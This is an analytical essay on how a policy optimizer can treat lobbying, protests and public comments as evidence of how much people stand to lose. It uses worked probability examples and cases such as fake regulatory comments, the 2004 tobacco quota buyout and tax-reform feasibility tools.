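In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator nicknamed the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted statements that each group might endorse, predicted how its members would rank them, and revised the leading draft after the members criticized it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

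The system searched for common ground, so it didn't need to measure intensity. A ranking doesn't distinguish a member who finds a statement slightly irritating from one who would lose his business. But the written criticisms could contain this information, and a system of this kind could ask follow-up questions that a fixed survey can't.

Asking people takes time, and a random sample may miss those with the most at stake. In a city of 500,000, a survey of 1,000 residents would include only three or four of the 1,800 small van owners, so an optimizer would have to decide which groups to survey more heavily.

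Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a similar problem in pluralistic alignment, the attempt to train AI models to serve people who want different things. A model predicts which of two answers each person would prefer, and the researchers can replace only some of its guesses with the person's real choice. Their method picks the next question by multiplying three factors:

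estimated error in the guess × priority of the person's group × (*U* + 0.5)<sup>*ρ* − 1</sup>

*U* measures how accurately the training data already represent that person, up to a maximum of 1. When *ρ* is 1, the last factor has no effect. Ding and colleagues also tried −5, which favours people the model represents badly. At that setting, correcting the same error counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a *U* of 0.7 as for someone with a *U* of 0.9.

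With real answers for 20 per cent of the comparisons, this setting closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on real answers. These training experiments used synthetic preferences from profiles, not from actual people.

"Welfare" in this study means how accurately the data represent someone. The method doesn't estimate how much anyone would gain or lose from a policy, so it would help an optimizer find out what van owners think, but not how much their losses should count. It also relies on other AI models to estimate where the guesses are wrong. If all the models had the same mistaken idea of van owners, the estimated error would be low and van owners would get few questions. Someone also has to choose a number for the group's priority, and the van owners' association would have a strong reason to lobby for a high one.

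### When groups know what counts

Groups will produce more of a signal once they know that an optimizer responds to it. Suppose the council's optimizer adds €500 to the ban's estimated cost for each objection it receives. The ban has a net benefit of €20 million, so 40,000 objections would cancel it. At €5 each, they would cost €200,000, which the delivery company could profitably spend to avoid losing €12 million. At one cent each, they would cost €400, and the company would buy them even if the ban would cost it only €1,000. The optimizer would receive the same 40,000 objections whether the company stood to lose €12 million or €1,000.

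Random surveys are harder to flood, because the surveyor chooses whom to ask. But an association can still tell its members what to answer if someone calls. A fixed budget of credits limits such coaching, since a van owner who spends all his credits on the ban has none left for schools or parking. He can still move credits away from an issue his side is sure to win, though, so his votes may partly reflect how close he thinks each contest is.

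People can also fake pressure, as both sides did in 2017 when regulators took public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to the New York attorney general's 2021 report, a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million fake comments, and a college student who supported the rule submitted another 7.7 million. A regulator who counted comments would have learned very little about what Americans wanted and even less about how much they cared.

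In a more recent case, Southern California's air quality agency rejected rules in June 2025 that would have encouraged people to buy electric heat pumps instead of gas heaters. The board voted 7 to 5 against the rules after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

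Some of the comments appear to have used people's names without their knowledge. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency's own executive director received an email thanking him for his "opposition". According to Planning Magazine, staff contacted about 175 of the listed senders. Five replied, and three said they hadn't written. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026.

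Three out of five is a poor estimate of the share of comments that were fake, because only 3 per cent of the people contacted replied, and someone whose name has been misused may be especially likely to do so. It also isn't clear that AI wrote the comments. CiviClick's chief executive told Canary Media that the company hadn't used AI in this campaign, although it offers AI tools for personalizing messages. Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area have also received fraudulent comments, again without proof that AI produced them.

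Even if every comment had been genuine, the number of comments would be weak evidence of intensity if sending one took only a few clicks. The amount spent on a campaign does indicate the minimum its funder had at stake, but AI lowers that minimum too. A campaign of 20,000 comments shows that someone cared enough to spend €100,000 if each comment cost €5, but only €200 if each cost one cent.

### What cheaper advocacy would do

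Under the contest formula, making advocacy easier makes political pressure a better guide to stakes if it reduces the burden on ordinary people more than the burden on companies. A parent could ask an AI system to find the relevant rule, explain how it would affect her child's asthma, and draft a comment in ten minutes.

Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, thinks easier access to knowledge could shift power towards citizens in this way. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions made them better informed, but by about as much as an ordinary internet search, so AI may not improve much on what people already had. Page adds that the hopeful scenario depends on AI systems that serve their users' interests.

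The same fall in costs could also make pressure uninformative. Objections from the van owners' association were useful evidence when it was three times as likely to object to a costly rule as to a cheap one. If AI made objecting almost free, the association might object to 99 in 100 costly rules and 95 in 100 cheap ones, so an objection would be only about 4 per cent more likely when the rule was costly.

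AI could give the families of asthmatic children a voice for the first time and, at the same time, lead every group to object to everything. The optimizer would then have fairer information about who was on each side, but worse information about how much they cared.

Checking that each comment comes from a real person would stop the company from inventing 40,000 objectors, but it wouldn't restore the information about intensity, which requires something to be scarce. A council could let each resident file, say, five objections a year, so that using one on the diesel ban meant giving up a chance to object to something else. This is a crude version of a fixed budget of credits, and it would have the same trouble comparing a desperate van owner with a contented retiree.

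Checking who sends the extra comments could show which effect is stronger. If AI is narrowing the gap in how easily different groups can organize, more comments should come from people who rarely took part before, such as tenants and patients. When an agency contacts a random sample of these commenters, most should confirm that they wrote. The agency would need to keep trying until most of the sample replied, which the Californian staff didn't manage. If the extra comments come mainly from campaigns run by the same companies and associations as before, AI has mostly made those campaigns cheaper to run.

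Researchers could check whether pressure still reflects intensity by comparing it with a separate measure of stakes. They could estimate how much a range of rules would cost van owners, perhaps from their accounts, and see whether the association still objected more to the expensive ones. A shrinking difference in its response would be a warning, even if every comment were genuine. If the association used to write ten times as many comments about a rule that cost ten times as much, and now writes the same number about both, the number of comments no longer indicates how much is at stake.

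The documented cases so far suggest that pressure is becoming less informative, but they are a biased sample. Investigators and journalists look for fraud, so they are unlikely to document a parent using AI to write an honest comment. The Californian case also doesn't show how much of the problem AI causes, since the net neutrality campaigns produced hundreds of times as many fake comments without it.

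## How an optimizer can weigh a political constraint

An optimizer can use a weak signal if it has an estimate of the signal's strength. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here the observation is that the people who would lose from a reform have blocked it, and the two hypotheses are that their losses would be high or low.

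### The same blockade by two groups

Take an invented reform that would end a guaranteed price and save consumers $120 million. The losers' measured losses come to $100 million. There is also a 0.3 probability that they would suffer losses nobody has measured, such as the loss of a skilled trade, which would bring the total to $150 million. Before anyone protests, the expected loss is

0.7 × $100m + 0.3 × $150m = $115m,

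so the reform pays by $5 million if every dollar counts equally.

In case A, the losers are 2,000 growers with a strong association, and each would lose at least $50,000. They fight almost everything, so they block the reform with probability 0.95 if their losses are high and 0.85 if they are low. When they do block it, the optimizer multiplies the odds of high losses by the likelihood ratio:

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.95 / 0.85) = 0.48

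Odds of 0.48 to 1 are a probability of 0.48 / 1.48, or 0.32. The expected loss rises to $116 million, but the reform still pays.

In case B, the losers are 200,000 scattered households, and each would lose at least $500. They rarely organize, so they block the reform with probability 0.40 if their losses are high and 0.05 if they are low. Now the calculation is

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.40 / 0.05) = 3.43,

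which is a probability of 0.77. The expected loss rises to $139 million, and the reform would do more harm than good.

The optimizer uses the protest only to revise the probability that it has missed something. Adding a loss for the protest itself would count the same loss twice. The reform is no longer worthwhile once that probability passes 0.4, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.56.

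By contrast, the growers' silence is more informative than the households'. The growers stay silent with probability 0.05 if their losses are high and 0.15 if they are low, so silence is three times as likely when their losses are low. The households usually stay silent either way.

| What happens | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high losses | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers block | 1.12 | 0.32 | $116m | $4m |
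| Growers stay silent | 0.33 | 0.13 | $106m | $14m |
| Households block | 8.00 | 0.77 | $139m | −$19m |
| Households stay silent | 0.63 | 0.21 | $111m | $9m |

The growers' reaction never changes the recommendation, because the reform yields a net gain whether or not they block it. The recommendation does depend on the households, who have a 15.5 per cent chance of blocking the reform. Dropping it if they would block it avoids an expected net loss of $19 million, so taking their reaction into account is worth about $2.9 million on average.

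*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes both kinds of group. In the model, a political leader learns from the size of a protest movement, but some extremists protest regardless of what they know, and other people abstain because they hope to benefit anyway. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) treats abstentions as information too.

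Legislators may already make a rough version of this adjustment. In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, Gause (2020) compared votes in three US Congresses in the 1990s with protests reported in the *New York Times*. Legislators were more likely to support protesters than non-protesters, and more likely to support low-income, minority and grassroots protesters than better-resourced ones. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, Gause explains that groups with few resources can protest only when an issue matters a great deal to them, while richer groups can protest regardless. The protests concerned civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties, so legislators may behave differently on other issues, such as farm prices.

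### The numbers people would dispute

A pluralist would object that 0.85 is too high for the growers. If groups save their political effort for the issues that matter to them, the growers might block a reform that costs them less only 40 per cent of the time. Their blockade would then raise the probability of high losses to 0.50 and the expected loss to $125 million, so the reform would no longer pay. A pluralist who agreed with Truman would also expect the households to organize if the reform really hurt them. If the probability that they would organize in that case were 0.90, their silence would lower the probability of high losses to 0.04.

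A capture theorist would accept the 0.85 but object to the households' 0.40. If free-riding keeps households from organizing however much they lose, their figure might be 0.06, barely above the 0.05 for low losses. A blockade would then raise the probability of high losses only to 0.34, and the reform would still be worthwhile. The theorist would also ask who had paid for the buses. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) suggests that cheap campaigning also brings the ratio closer to 1.

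Past behaviour can settle part of this argument. Suppose the growers' association fought 19 of the last 20 reforms that turned out to be costly for its members. Its blockade should lead the optimizer to drop this reform only if the association fought no more than 12 of 20 low-cost ones. The starting probability of 0.3 needs support from different evidence, such as how often earlier reforms hurt people more than official forecasts predicted.

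### Offering to pay

Economists usually treat compensation as a way to overcome opposition from the people a reform harms, as *Coalition Breaking and Policy Reform* (1990) does. Compensation can also be a test of how much those people would lose.

Suppose the government offers the growers $110 million after they block the reform. If the reform would cost them only $100 million, refusing the offer loses them $10 million, whereas opposing the reform cost them very little. Say they refuse with probability 0.9 if their losses are high and 0.2 if they are low. A refusal then raises the probability of high losses from 0.32 to 0.68 and the expected loss to $134 million, so the optimizer should drop the reform.

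But the growers may know that consumers stand to gain $120 million and hold out for a larger share. If bargaining raises the chance of refusal to 0.7 when losses are low, a refusal increases the probability of high losses to only 0.38. The expected loss is then $119 million, slightly less than the gain, so the reform is still worthwhile. Refusal of a final offer is therefore better evidence of high losses than refusal of an opening one, provided the growers believe the offer is final and expect the government to pay. A secret ballot of the growers would also be better than asking the association's leaders, who may refuse in order to keep their members.

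One advantage of this test over measuring lobbying spending is that nobody needs money to refuse an offer. Poverty can still distort the result, because a grower in debt may accept less than the farm is worth to her.

### The tobacco buyout

In 2004 the United States paid tobacco farmers and landowners to give up a system that had limited production since the 1930s. The government guaranteed a minimum price and kept supply down with quotas on how much tobacco each farm could sell, so the right to sell became valuable property. By 2002 most of the roughly 57,000 active growers owned some quota and rented the rest from about 359,000 absentee owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*.

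The growers had their own reasons to want a change. The government had cut quotas by more than half since 1997 as exports fell, and growers competing for the remaining quota drove up rents. The buyout paid quota owners $7 per pound of quota and active growers $3 per pound, in ten yearly instalments. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid the total of about $9.6 billion, at a cost of about five cents a pack.

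The price was generous compared with what quota had sold for in Kentucky, where the average was between $1.75 and $2.58 a pound from 1999 to 2001. At 5 per cent interest, ten yearly payments of 70 cents have a present value of about $5.40, more than twice the highest of those averages.

By another measure the owners did badly. Kentucky quota rented for 62 cents a pound in 2001, and 62 cents a year forever is worth $12.40 at the same interest rate. Quota sold for much less because buyers expected the income to shrink or stop. The Congressional Research Service calculated that they were counting on only about five years of it. The owners' loss therefore depends on how long the programme would otherwise have lasted, and an optimizer has to settle that before it can judge any offer adequate.

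The growers' $3 looks more like a payment for political support. Ending the programme would lower the price of tobacco, but growers would stop paying rent for quota, which would largely offset the drop. Some growers still had real losses, especially those with small or inefficient farms who wanted to keep growing tobacco.

The buyout also shows how hard it is to tell, in real politics, whether people have accepted or refused an offer. Congress abolished everyone's quota, so no owner could keep it and turn down the money. The dispute that nearly defeated the bill was over whether to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, as many health groups and the manufacturer Philip Morris wanted. The final law left that regulation out. If the bill had failed, an optimizer might have concluded that the growers were holding out for more than $9.6 billion, when the obstacle was the dispute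 over regulation. Paying the people who could block the reform also did nothing for the health advocates who had wanted to keep quotas as a limit on production.

The payments were at least credible. *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (Brown 2013) reports that many recipients sold their future payments by assigning their contracts to banks. Banks probably would not have bought the payments if they had thought the next Congress was likely to cancel them. This may help explain why the growers accepted a deal that would shrink their numbers, contrary to what Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of inefficient subsidies might suggest. They no longer needed votes to protect the money, and their numbers had been falling for decades anyway. *The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra 2009) found that many farms stopped growing tobacco after the buyout and that those that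 remained were mostly larger.

### Tax reforms that can pass and tax reforms that help

A reform can be popular without being good, so an optimizer needs to report popularity and merit separately. Economists have worked out how to do this for income tax. *Towards politically feasible and welfare-improving tax reforms* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl, 2020) calls a reform politically feasible if a majority prefers it to the existing system. It concentrates on reforms in which the change in people's tax consistently rises or consistently falls with income, as it did in 78 per cent of 394 reforms in 33 rich countries since 2000.

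Let *h*(*y*) be the extra tax on someone with income *y*, which is negative for a tax cut. Let *R* be the extra revenue per person, which the government shares out equally. For a small reform, each person gains *R* − *h*(*y*). The reform is politically feasible if the person with the median income *y*<sub>m</sub> gains:

*R* − *h*(*y*<sub>m</sub>) > 0

One person is enough because the gains run in order of income. If richer people get larger tax cuts and the median earner comes out ahead, so does everyone above her. The reform raises welfare if

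Σ *g*(*y*) × [*R* − *h*(*y*)] > 0,

where the sum runs over everyone and *g*(*y*) is the welfare weight on a person with income *y*.

Suppose a country has 100 people, of whom 30 earn less than €20,000 and 70 earn more than €30,000. The government cuts the tax rate by one percentage point on income between €20,000 and €30,000. The 70 each save €100, which costs €7,000, so everyone's share of revenue falls by €70. If nobody changes how much they work, the 70 gain €30 each and the 30 lose €70 each. The reform would pass easily, but the gains and losses both total €2,100, so welfare falls if a euro is worth even slightly more to the 30 than to the 70.

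A reform may also raise welfare but fail politically, for example when it brings large gains to a few people and small losses to many, as Bierbrauer and Boyer (2018) note in *Politically Feasible Reforms of Non-Linear Tax Systems*. They mention another approach, in which the welfare weights can reflect political forces, but deliberately keep welfare and political feasibility separate. This lets them ask whether any reform of an existing tax system would both raise welfare and be politically feasible.

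They also calculate an upper limit on tax rates, above which everyone could gain from a cut. In a simplified version, the limit for high incomes is the rate at which the formula from the Dutch study gives high earners a weight of zero. If *a* is 3, the limit is 57 per cent when *e*, the response of earnings to tax, is 0.25, and 40 per cent when it is 0.5. Between the upper limit and a similar lower one, a majority would always gain from some cut in rates on incomes below the median or some increase in rates on incomes above it. Bierbrauer and colleagues found that American governments could have cut rates for the poor with majority support, and did. Top rates didn't rise, possibly because they were already close to the upper limit, though whether they were depends on how strongly people respond to tax.

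An optimizer should adopt the separation but not the majority test, which doesn't account for organized interests. Under that test, the invented reform would count as feasible because consumers outnumber the 2,000 growers blocking it.

### What each promise costs

The Dutch Ministry of Finance assesses reforms with a method that comes closer to the politics governments face. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (Verhagen, Schellekens and Garstka, 2025) describes TaxSolver, which searches for the best tax code that keeps a list of political promises. In the published test, on simulated households, the promises were that no household would lose more than 5 per cent of its net income, revenue would stay within 1.5 per cent of its current level, and nobody would lose more than a set share of each extra euro earned. With that share set at 65 or 75 per cent, TaxSolver found reforms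 that cut the number of tax rules from 15 to 9 or 8.

Verhagen and colleagues then tried 92 combinations of promises. For 21 combinations, the program proved that no reform could keep every promise. One of these combined a 55 per cent cap with a maximum loss of 4 per cent. The program traced the conflict to the cap, the revenue limit and the income guarantees of 22 households, and giving up any one of the three would have made a reform possible. Tighter promises generally made the tax code more complicated but didn't cost more revenue. Ministers can therefore see what they would get for each concession.

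About 60 per cent of households would lose slightly under the two main reforms, to pay for large gains among the poorest. If people voted only on their own incomes, both reforms would fail the majority test even though they are consistent with every promise on the list. Calling a policy "politically feasible" is therefore not very informative without specifying who could block it and how.

TaxSolver also takes the promises as given. It would treat a 5 per cent limit on losses the same way whether the limit protects families who couldn't cope with larger losses or a government that fears bad press.

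### What to show the people who decide

The optimizer should report the first-best policy, the best policy that could pass, the gap between them, and its interpretation of the gap. Suppose the growers in case A would tolerate a reform half the size, with half of every gain and loss. The full reform has an expected net gain of $3.8 million and the half-size one $1.9 million, so the gap is $1.9 million.

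That figure is an average of two very different possibilities, so it isn't simply the price of giving in to a lobby. There is a 68 per cent chance that the growers' losses are low and their resistance is costing the country $10 million, and a 32 per cent chance that their losses are high and their resistance is saving it $15 million. If the losses are high, even the half-size reform does harm. Officials who see both possibilities can decide whether to pay for a better estimate of the losses before they compromise.

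In case B, the households' blockade changes the first-best policy itself. The full reform is now expected to lose a net $19 million, and the half-size reform would lose half as much, so the best policy is no reform. The gap is zero, so officials have no reason to look for a way around the households.

The report should also state the welfare weights, because an optimizer can't infer them from the blockade. If a grower's dollar is weighted 4 per cent more than a consumer's, the full reform in case A no longer has a net benefit. The report should list any effect on who holds power later separately, with the evidence, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the growers' present loss.

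Finally, officials should be able to change the probabilities themselves. A minister who has dealt with the growers' association for years may think it opposes policies more selectively than the optimizer's figure of 0.85 implies. If she lowers that figure to 0.60, the expected loss rises just above $120 million, and the full reform is no longer the first-best policy.
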